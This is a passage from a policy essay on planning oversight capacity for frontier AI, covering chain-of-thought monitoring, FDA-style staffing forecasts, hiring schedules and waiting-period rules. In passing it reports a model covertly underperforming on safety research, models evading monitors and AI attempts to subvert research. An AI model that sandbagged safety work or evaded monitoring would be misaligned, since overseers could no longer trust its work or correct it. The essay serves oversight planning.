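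The decline may be partly reversible. *Monitorability Is Trainable* (2026) describes a training method that made models' reasoning more useful to monitors, whether or not it had previously deteriorated. It is still unclear whether the gains last through further training or against a model that tries to evade monitoring. According to the paper, monitoring can also fail in different ways. The reasoning may omit the relevant information or state it unclearly, or the monitor may draw the wrong conclusion from a clear statement. Using more computing power to run a stronger monitor helps with the last two problems, but it can't recover information that the reasoning never contained. The developer would have to look for that elsewhere, for example in the model's actions or internal activity. Pachocki sees promise in combining monitors of reasoning with monitors of internal activity.

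Giving monitors less information also creates more work for people, because the developer may have to flag more sessions to keep catching nine violations in ten. If the flag rate rose from 0.1 to 0.5 per cent, the team above would need 209 reviewers instead of 42, even if agent activity stayed the same.

Pachocki expects AI progress to be "bottlenecked by confidence in monitoring" and argues that confidence in safety has to limit how fast developers scale their models. He wants companies' voluntary safety frameworks to become widely required standards for continued development, enforced by outside auditors, governments or international bodies. In effect, developers could continue only if their oversight worked well enough, regardless of how many people or chips they assigned to it.

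Such a rule needs evidence that outsiders can check. *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2026) proposes that developers report five indicators, including outsiders' access to the reasoning, its faithfulness and how well monitors detect misbehaviour. Each indicator has already been disclosed by at least one leading developer, so reporting is feasible. But the disclosures rely largely on the developers' own tests, and the paper recommends that evaluators with deeper access audit several companies.

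### Can models do the safety work?

OpenAI's answer to these limits is to have AI help develop the safeguards as well as run them. Pachocki argues for this in the same essay, noting that earlier safety advances came out of general AI progress. Chain-of-thought monitoring, for example, became possible only with reasoning models. He wants OpenAI's increasingly automated research to focus on new ideas for alignment and monitoring, and on building safety cases step by step for more capable models. If this works, the supply of safety research will grow with computing power too.

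Automation can help more with a shortage of researchers than with a shortage of trustworthy judgement. Pachocki acknowledges that current training methods generally improve abilities that are easy to measure faster than those that are hard to quantify. Success at finding a bug in a sandbox is easy to measure, because someone can test whether the bug is real, but it is harder to measure how well a model judges whether a safety case is convincing. OpenAI leaves that kind of decision to people, who still "decide whether to scale, pause, or deploy systems", according to a company post quoted by Fortune.

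Models also may not do safety work as well as they can. Mowshowitz (2026), in *GPT-6 Astra Covertly Underperforms on Safety Research Tasks*, discusses evidence that OpenAI's model did worse on such tasks without making this apparent. He considers this failure especially dangerous because a misaligned model that sabotaged safety research could pass its faults on to its successors. Even if the cause is harmless, a developer can't count an hour of a model's safety research as an hour of oversight capacity without checking the quality of the work.

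Automation is still worthwhile, because without it people could read only a tiny fraction of a million sessions. But automation removes one bottleneck and leaves several smaller ones, each of which depends on people who take months to hire.

### METR's review of Anthropic's safeguards

In October 2026, METR published an outside assessment of how much Anthropic's safeguards were reducing risk. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) had argued that the risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned models was low as of July. Its first supporting claim was that the models were unlikely to have strong covert capabilities. The report described Anthropic's automated monitoring in an appendix and included Claude's review of the risk assessment.

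In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) agreed with Anthropic that the risk was low, but only as a best guess. They based this mainly on the models' limited capabilities, not on Anthropic's safeguards or alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk. Examples that Anthropic left out of the public version of the report led them to think the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

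METR described the review as relatively lightweight. Its staff worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report, so they did not retest the monitors. Anthropic could have vetoed publication, but it removed nothing, and METR did not change its conclusions.

If limited capabilities are the main reason the risk is low, Anthropic cannot assume it will stay low as its models improve. Before its models become able to cause catastrophic harm covertly, the company would need monitors that outsiders have good reason to trust. Checking those monitors takes time, and more computing power can only partly speed it up.

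## How could a safety organisation forecast its own needs?

Every year the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) forecasts how many people it needs to review drugs, and outsiders have checked the results. Its method is a useful starting point for AI developers, who also need scarce experts to judge products before a deadline.

### How the FDA forecasts its review staff

Before the 1990s, the FDA sometimes lacked the staff to review drugs on time. In 1992 Congress let it charge drug companies fees, and in return the agency committed to targets for timely review. Each year it calculates how much to raise the fees to cover its growing workload, a step it calls the capacity planning adjustment. Eastern Research Group's *Evaluation of FDA Resource Capacity Planning for PDUFA, BsUFA and GDUFA* (2025) covers the adjustment for new drugs, generic drugs and biosimilars (close copies of biological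 drugs).

The method needs a count of each kind of work, such as new drug applications, labelling changes and meetings with companies. It also needs the hours that each kind takes. Staff record their hours at least every two weeks, and the agency averages the hours per submission over the past three years. Statistical models forecast next year's submissions, and then

people needed = sum of (forecast submissions × hours per submission) / 2,080

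where 2,080 is the number of hours in a full-time year. The agency adds time for training, leave and administration, and subtracts the staff it expects to have after planned hiring and departures. Managers adjust the difference, and the agency multiplies it by the full cost of one employee.

Suppose the FDA expects 200 applications at 1,040 hours each and 1,000 meetings at 104 hours each. That is 312,000 hours of work, or 150 people if we ignore training and leave. If it will have 130, it needs 20 more.

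From 2003 the FDA had used a simpler formula, which took the percentage change in a rolling average of submissions and weighted each kind of submission by its share of the work. If the number of submissions stayed the same but each took twice as long to review, the formula showed no change. In 2007 the agency added a factor for complexity, calculated from counts of five review activities, but later dropped it because it did not work as intended.

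Replacing the formula took several years. According to FDA's *Resource Capacity Planning and Modernized Time Reporting*, the first centre began the new time reporting in 2018, the forecasting team followed in 2020, and the agency first used the full method to set fees for 2021. Mezher (2020) reports in *PDUFA, BsUFA resource capacity planning* that the consultancy Booz Allen Hamilton had recommended refinements before then. A safety team that wants a forecast next year should therefore start recording its hours now.

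Eastern Research Group, which the FDA hired for an evaluation, found that the agency's staffing forecasts came within 10 per cent of the actual figures every year. The forecasts for biosimilars tended to be too low, because the agency had few submissions and little history to work from. Most AI safety teams have similarly little data on which to base a forecast.

Even a 10 per cent error in a staffing forecast can be large compared with the number of people to hire. If an agency has 1,000 reviewers and forecasts a need for 1,100, the true need could be anywhere from 990 to 1,210, so it might need anywhere from no new reviewers to 210. Recorded hours also understate the work required if overloaded reviewers have been cutting reviews short.

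The FDA has also hired far fewer people than its formula called for. Citeline's *PDUFA Needs More Than 300 Additional FTEs* reports that the formula's result for 2021 was over 300 additional staff, at a cost of $98.7 million. The agency funded only a small fraction of them, partly because it doubted it could hire so many. Citeline's *US FDA User Fee Staffing* found that managers had overruled the formula every time except once, always by lowering the result.

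One reason is that the agency caps hiring at its largest annual net gain in staff from the past five years. The cap makes sense for setting fees, since companies should not pay for reviewers the agency can't recruit. But a plan that contains only the capped number doesn't show the shortfall. Eastern Research Group suggested that the FDA publish each factor its managers considered and how much it changed the result. A safety team should similarly report both how many people it needs and how many it expects to hire, so that executives know how much work will go undone.

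### Correcting a forecast with similar cases

The FDA's method works best for tasks the agency has done many times. For less familiar work, planners can use reference class forecasting, which corrects an estimate using the errors people made in similar past cases. The psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky proposed the idea in the 1970s, and the planning researcher Bent Flyvbjerg turned it into a procedure for large construction projects. The planner collects comparable projects, calculates how far each overran its estimate, and raises the new estimate by enough to cover a chosen share of those overruns.

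The UK Treasury added a version of this to its guidance in 2003. It called the increases optimism-bias uplifts and took them from a study of 50 large public projects by the engineering consultancy Mott MacDonald. The uplift for capital costs ranged from 2 to 24 per cent for a standard building and from 10 to 200 per cent for projects to develop new equipment or software. Planners started at the top of the range and could lower the uplift only as they showed they had dealt with particular risks.

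In 2004 Flyvbjerg prepared uplifts for Britain's Department for Transport, which are percentages that planners add to a project's cost estimate depending on how much risk of an overrun they will accept. For a rail project, adding 40 per cent gave an even chance of staying within the new estimate, and adding 57 per cent cut the chance of an overrun to one in five. The uplifts were applied early on to Edinburgh's proposed second tram line, where they raised the basic estimate of £255 million to £357 million at 40 per cent or £400 million at 57 per cent.

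Some evidence suggests that the method improves forecasts. In 2016, Jordy Batselier and Mario Vanhoucke used data from real projects to compare it with two common alternatives, one that simulated many possible outcomes and one that extrapolated from a project's progress so far. They found it the most accurate of the three for both cost and time. It is harder to say whether the Treasury's uplifts made British forecasts more accurate. A fair test has to count overestimates as well as underestimates, because fewer projects will exceed their budgets if every budget is larger, even if the new estimates are worse. For example, if projects typically overrun by 20 per cent and planners add 57 per cent, the typical estimate goes from 17 per cent too low to 31 per cent too high.

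A safety team's best reference cases are its own past tests and hires. For each test, it can compare how many days testers expected to need with how many they took. For each hire, it can compare the expected and actual time from approving the position to having a trained reviewer. This would counter a habit Buehler and colleagues found in students, who planned around how they imagined the work would go and dismissed their earlier delays.

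Public data can help forecast the number of releases. R&D World (2026) cites a tracker that put the median gap between a leading developer's frontier releases at 49 days in 2026, down from about 170 in 2023. That is a rise from roughly two releases a year to more than seven, or about 50 per cent a year.

Testing times are less useful as reference cases because they don't show how many staff-days a thorough test needed. *Pre-Deployment Safety Testing Timelines for Frontier AI Models* collects examples, including METR's three weeks of active work on GPT-5, and quotes the EU's code of practice, under which at least 20 business days is appropriate for most evaluations. A testing window shows only how long a developer allowed, and the code's figure is a standard.

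The Treasury's wide range for equipment and development projects suggests adding a large uplift to the estimate for the first test of a new danger. The team can reduce the uplift once it has run the test a few times.

### A worked forecast

A hypothetical team tests three releases a quarter for five areas of risk, and each area takes 40 staff-days per release, which makes 600 staff-days a quarter. If each person can spend 55 days a quarter on testing, the team needs about 11 people. In a year's time, it expects to test six releases a quarter for six areas of risk, at 50 staff-days per area. It would then need 1,800 staff-days a quarter, or about 33 people, three times as many as now.

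The team also prepares a low and a high case. The table rounds the number of people up.

| Case | Releases a quarter | Risk areas | Staff-days per area | Total staff-days | People |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Now | 3 | 5 | 40 | 600 | 11 |
| In a year, low | 4 | 5 | 45 | 900 | 17 |
| In a year, central | 6 | 6 | 50 | 1,800 | 33 |
| In a year, high | 8 | 7 | 60 | 3,360 | 62 |

If the team followed the industry's recent trend, it would go from three releases to between four and five. The central case assumes faster growth. The high case assumes that all three inputs exceed the central forecast together, which is plausible because faster progress tends to raise all three. If only the number of releases reached its high value, the team would need 44 people.

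Testers may have fewer than the assumed 55 days a quarter for testing. A quarter has about 65 working days, so the assumption leaves only ten for leave, training, meetings and everything else. In the FDA's programme for new drugs, the work that counts towards the fee calculation took between 31 and 42 per cent of all recorded hours, and the rest included leave, training, administration, research and policy work. Those figures cover whole programmes, including people who do little reviewing, so they understate the share of time a full-time tester could spend testing. Still, if testers had only 40 per cent of their time for testing, or 26 days a quarter, the central case would require 70 people instead of 33.

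The team also needs reserve capacity, because releases don't arrive at even intervals. It therefore plans to be busy 80 per cent of the time, which means counting on 44 days per person and employing 41 people in the central case. If the workload grows steadily from 600 to 1,800 staff-days and a new tester takes nine months to hire and train, the hiring schedule is as follows:

| Date needed | Staff-days a quarter | People, with reserve | Latest date to approve hiring |
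|---|---|---|---|
| Now | 600 | 14 | nine months ago |
| In 3 months | 790 | 18 | six months ago |
| In 6 months | 1,040 | 24 | three months ago |
| In 9 months | 1,370 | 32 | today |
| In 12 months | 1,800 | 41 | in three months |

A team that has 14 people today and no hiring under way will be four people short in three months and ten short in six, whatever it decides now. In the meantime, managers can move people from other teams, bring in outside testers or release fewer models. If past hiring shows that nine months is an optimistic estimate, with one in five hires taking longer than a year, the team should also approve the last group today.

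Anthropic transferred more than 100 of its staff to safety work in the autumn of 2026, according to Constantin (2026), in *Anthropic’s next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit*. The company also delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026) reports that the delay helped the company move people to security and monitoring, where they found and fixed more than 18,000 security issues. Transferring staff is much faster than hiring, but they still need to learn the work, and their old teams may want them back once the delay ends.

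The reserve of eight people is far too small to cover a wrong forecast. Working at full capacity, 41 people can do 2,255 staff-days a quarter, which is two thirds of the work in the high case. If the developer regards the high case as the 90th percentile and considers being a staff-day short nine times as bad as having one idle, the newsvendor rule gives a staff of 62. In the low case, they would spend only about a quarter of their testing time on releases and could use the rest to build new tests and attack the company's monitors.

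A developer that won't pay for 62 staff could hire 41, train 21 people elsewhere in the company as substitutes, and agree to delay any release the team can't fully test. In the high case, testing each release takes 420 staff-days. Without the substitutes, the team could test five of the eight releases each quarter, and the other three would have to wait.

### Comparing the forecast with the outcome

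The team should expect its forecast to be wrong and correct it routinely, as Bell did for its trunk lines. The FDA compares forecast and actual values after each fiscal year. Demand in the worked example triples in a year, so a safety team needs to make this comparison at least every quarter, and immediately when a model crosses a capability threshold.

The comparison is most useful if the team splits the error into its parts. Suppose the team forecast 1,800 staff-days but tested seven releases for six areas of risk at 58 staff-days each. The total was 2,436, or 35 per cent more than forecast:

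(7/6) × (6/6) × (58/50) = 1.17 × 1 × 1.16 = 1.35

The extra release and the longer tests contributed about equally. The team should ask the people who plan releases why they expected six, and ask its own testers why the work took longer. The total alone would not show two separate problems. It could also hide errors that offset each other, for example if the company dropped a release but the remaining tests took longer than expected.

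The direction of the errors matters as well as their size. If forecasts are equally likely to be too high or too low, four quarterly underestimates in a row will happen by chance only one time in 16. But a team whose work is tripling every year can't wait four quarters to learn that its forecasts are biased. Individual tests provide evidence much sooner. Six releases a quarter, each tested in six areas of risk, give 36 comparisons between expected and actual days. Chance alone would make 26 or more of those tests run over less than one time in a hundred. The true probability is somewhat higher because tests of the same model may run over for the same reason.

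The team also has to update its figure for effort per test. The FDA's three-year average works for reviews that change slowly. If testing effort had been growing by 25 per cent a year, a team that now spends 40 days on each test would have averaged 32.5 over the past three years but would need 50 next year. Bell's filter, which corrected each forecast by part of the error and tracked growth separately, would suit testing better. If the estimate was 50 days and the actual figure was 58, correcting by half the error would raise the estimate to 54, and the planner would then add the expected growth.

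The records should include work that testers did not finish. If a tester stops after 40 days because the release date has arrived and thinks the test needed another 15, the planning record should show 55 days. Recording only the 40 days worked would make next year's forecast too low, even if everyone records their hours honestly.

After a year or two of forecasts, the team can use its past errors as a reference class for adjusting new ones. Suppose actual work was typically 20 per cent above forecast, and exceeded it by more than 50 per cent one time in five. The team could then raise a forecast of 1,800 staff-days to 2,160 for an even chance of having enough capacity, or to 2,700 for a four in five chance. It should reduce this uplift as its forecasts improve, or it will correct for the same mistake twice.

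### Which measures to collect

Staff-days and releases show whether the team kept to its plan but are weak evidence of whether the oversight worked. Chan and colleagues propose 14 metrics for companies that are automating their research. The five in the table are the most useful for a capacity plan.

| Metric | What the company records | Use in the plan |
|---|---|---|
| Researcher time allocation | Hours that people spend on oversight and other work | Updates the effort per test or review |
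| AI permission lists | Actions that AI systems may take with and without human approval | Gives early warning of new work |
| Oversight red-teaming | Share of staged sabotage attempts that the company's oversight catches | Tests whether existing capacity works |
| AI subversion incidents | Number and severity of real attempts to undermine research | Shows changes in demand |
| Oversight effectiveness retrospectives | Defects in AI-generated work, by level of oversight | Estimates the oversight gap |

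Chan and colleagues consider time allocation and permission lists among the easiest things to start tracking. Software can record time automatically, though this raises privacy concerns. A permission list takes little effort to maintain and is unusually valuable for forecasting, because permissions change before the agents' work does. If a company decides that agents may change security settings without approval from next month, the safety team can work out now how many more actions its monitors will have to cover.

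Incident counts can rise simply because detection improves. Red-teaming can help to correct for this by measuring the share of staged attempts that monitors catch. Suppose monitors find 12 real attempts by AI systems to subvert the work in one quarter and catch 60 per cent of staged ones, then find 18 the next quarter and catch 90 per cent. Dividing the number of real attempts found by the catch rate gives about 20 in both quarters, so the increase came entirely from better monitoring. This works only if real attempts are about as hard to catch as staged ones. They may not be, because an AI system that people instruct to subvert the work may behave differently from one that does so on its own.

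Retrospectives take the most effort, but they come closest to measuring the gap itself. Suppose a company later examines 1,000 changes written by agents and finds defects in 1 per cent of those that people fully reviewed and 3 per cent of those they only skimmed. If people skimmed 400 of them, fuller review would have prevented about eight defects. The comparison is fair only if both groups carried similar risks. Reviewers normally give risky changes more attention, which makes full review look less effective than it is, so the company should choose a sample for full review at random.

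Some of these figures would reveal weaknesses to attackers or commercial plans to rivals. Chan and colleagues suggest that companies could share sensitive metrics only with outside auditors or key government officials.

### Gating rules

A gating rule limits the harm from a bad forecast by making work wait until specified oversight is in place. Many developers already have similar rules. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists commitments to halt deployment or development if dangerous capabilities appear before suitable safeguards. OpenAI says it will slow or stop work on systems it can't sufficiently safeguard. These commitments apply once someone has judged a risk to be too high, but a rule for capacity planning has to apply earlier, when the people who would make that judgement haven't had time to run the tests.

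The rule also has to cover use inside the company, since models can do harm from there too, as OpenAI's did in July 2026. METR's *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment* (2025) notes that a powerful model is a security risk even in storage, because someone could steal it. The paper calls for earlier tests and for better forecasts of a model's capabilities before training begins.

*Delaying Internal Deployments Until After X Days of Safety Testing* (Anna Wang, 2026) proposes a minimum testing period before internal use. A developer would send an auditor a hash, a short fingerprint of the model's exact weights. For a fixed number of calendar days afterwards, staff could use that version only for safety testing. Lawmakers would set the period at 10 days to start and might raise it to 90, because longer tasks, memory and large groups of agents cause problems that take longer to find.

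The developer could keep training the model during the wait. Wang considered blocking training of the next version too, but rejected this because it would give developers a reason to submit fewer versions for testing. Developers would also keep improving their methods during the wait, and could make a larger jump when it ended. In an emergency, the auditor could release one named version early to deal with a specific incident, and the body in charge of the rule would then confirm or revoke the decision.

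Anthropic adopted a narrower rule on 30 November 2026. It will wait 14 days before using a new frontier model to help build its successors, and may lengthen the wait over time. Wang's rule would also cover internal work unrelated to building the next model. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), an essay by Anthropic's chief executive, presents speed limits on self-improving AI as one of five principles for legislation. It suggests a first waiting period of perhaps 60 to 90 days, much longer than Anthropic's own.

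Even with a guaranteed minimum period for testing, a developer needs enough testers to finish within it. In the central case above, each release needs 300 staff-days of work. A 14-day wait contains ten working days, so 30 people would have to work on that release alone to finish in time. The 20 business days in the EU's code would require 15 people, and 90 calendar days would require about five.

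The best rule is therefore probably to let staff use the model once a minimum period has passed and the team has completed a list of tests fixed in advance. An understaffed team would be under pressure to shorten the tests if they were the only requirement, and with only a minimum period, the company could let the time pass without testing much. The minimum period also removes the reward for finishing early, so testers have time to follow up anything strange.

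### Delay, gaming and uncovered models

Such waiting periods seem to delay AI progress only modestly. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, estimates that if the wait applied to every model improvement, 60 to 90 days would postpone the full automation of AI research by about two months, and Anthropic's 14 days would postpone it by about two weeks. Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, find that a 60-day wait would postpone superintelligence (AI far beyond human ability) by about four months and a 14-day wait by 37 days. The wait slows researchers only a little because they keep working with the previous model, which is only slightly worse.

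Both estimates use the AI Futures Project's model of AI progress, so their agreement is weak evidence. Lifland also stresses that the uncertainty is large. But if the estimates are roughly right, a waiting period gives existing testers more time with each model and does little to help recruitment. A nine-month lead time is more than twice the delay from a 60-day wait, so a developer short of testers still has to start recruiting in advance.

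A waiting period can even increase the work, because staff will want to use the latest checkpoint. If a company submitted one every week and gave each the full 300 staff-days of tests, it would need 3,900 staff-days a quarter, or 71 people, compared with 33 for six releases. It could test only what had changed since the previous version, but then someone would have to decide how much testing each change needs. Submitting fewer versions would be simpler, and the company would lose little if the older version was nearly as good.

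Developers may also try to keep models outside the rule. Wang's proposal covers a family of models as soon as any version is substantially more capable than the last model to complete its wait. This makes the rule hard to avoid through many small improvements, because they add up until a version passes the threshold. If the rule compared each version only with the one before, a developer could improve its models by 5 per cent at a time and never trigger a 10 per cent threshold. The weak point is measuring capability, since the developer will usually know more about its model than the auditor does. Wang would penalise a company that said a model was not covered and later found that it was.

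Even a company that isn't gaming the rule can move its computing power to models the rule doesn't cover, as OpenAI did when it restricted Astra. Work on those models needs oversight too, so a capacity plan should include the models that staff will use while they wait.

Limits on computing power address this more directly. *Comparing AI R&D compute caps and deployment lags* (elifland and romeo, 2026) weighs waiting periods against a cap on the share of computing power used to make models more capable. It rates caps as similar or slightly better, and favours using both if politics allows, because a cap slows development immediately while a waiting period has more effect in the long run. A cap also helps a safety team by limiting how many research agents can run, and so how much there is to monitor.

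A gate on public release alone can let a company keep improving and using models that nobody outside has seen. *Beware delaying public deployment* therefore argues against holding back releases unless developers also delay development and internal use. Patel (2026), in *Anthropic & OpenAI should release their secret internal models*, would go further and require a model to be in public use for at least 90 days before it helps to build its successor. Millions of users would find faults that a small team might miss, but they would also be exposed to those faults. The public period would be safer if it added to testing before release rather than replacing it. At the current median gap of 49 days, a developer would normally release at least one newer model before the 90 days were over.

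All these rules depend on someone who can see what a company runs. *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Dean and Larsen, 2026) proposes that companies log every workload with its chip-hours, its purpose and the model involved. The paper argues that the basic version of this log could not verify a slowdown if companies tried to cheat, but that additional auditing could limit the error to about 6 per cent. Even if no law required the log, it would help the safety team by showing agent activity growing on models that the team had left out of its forecast.
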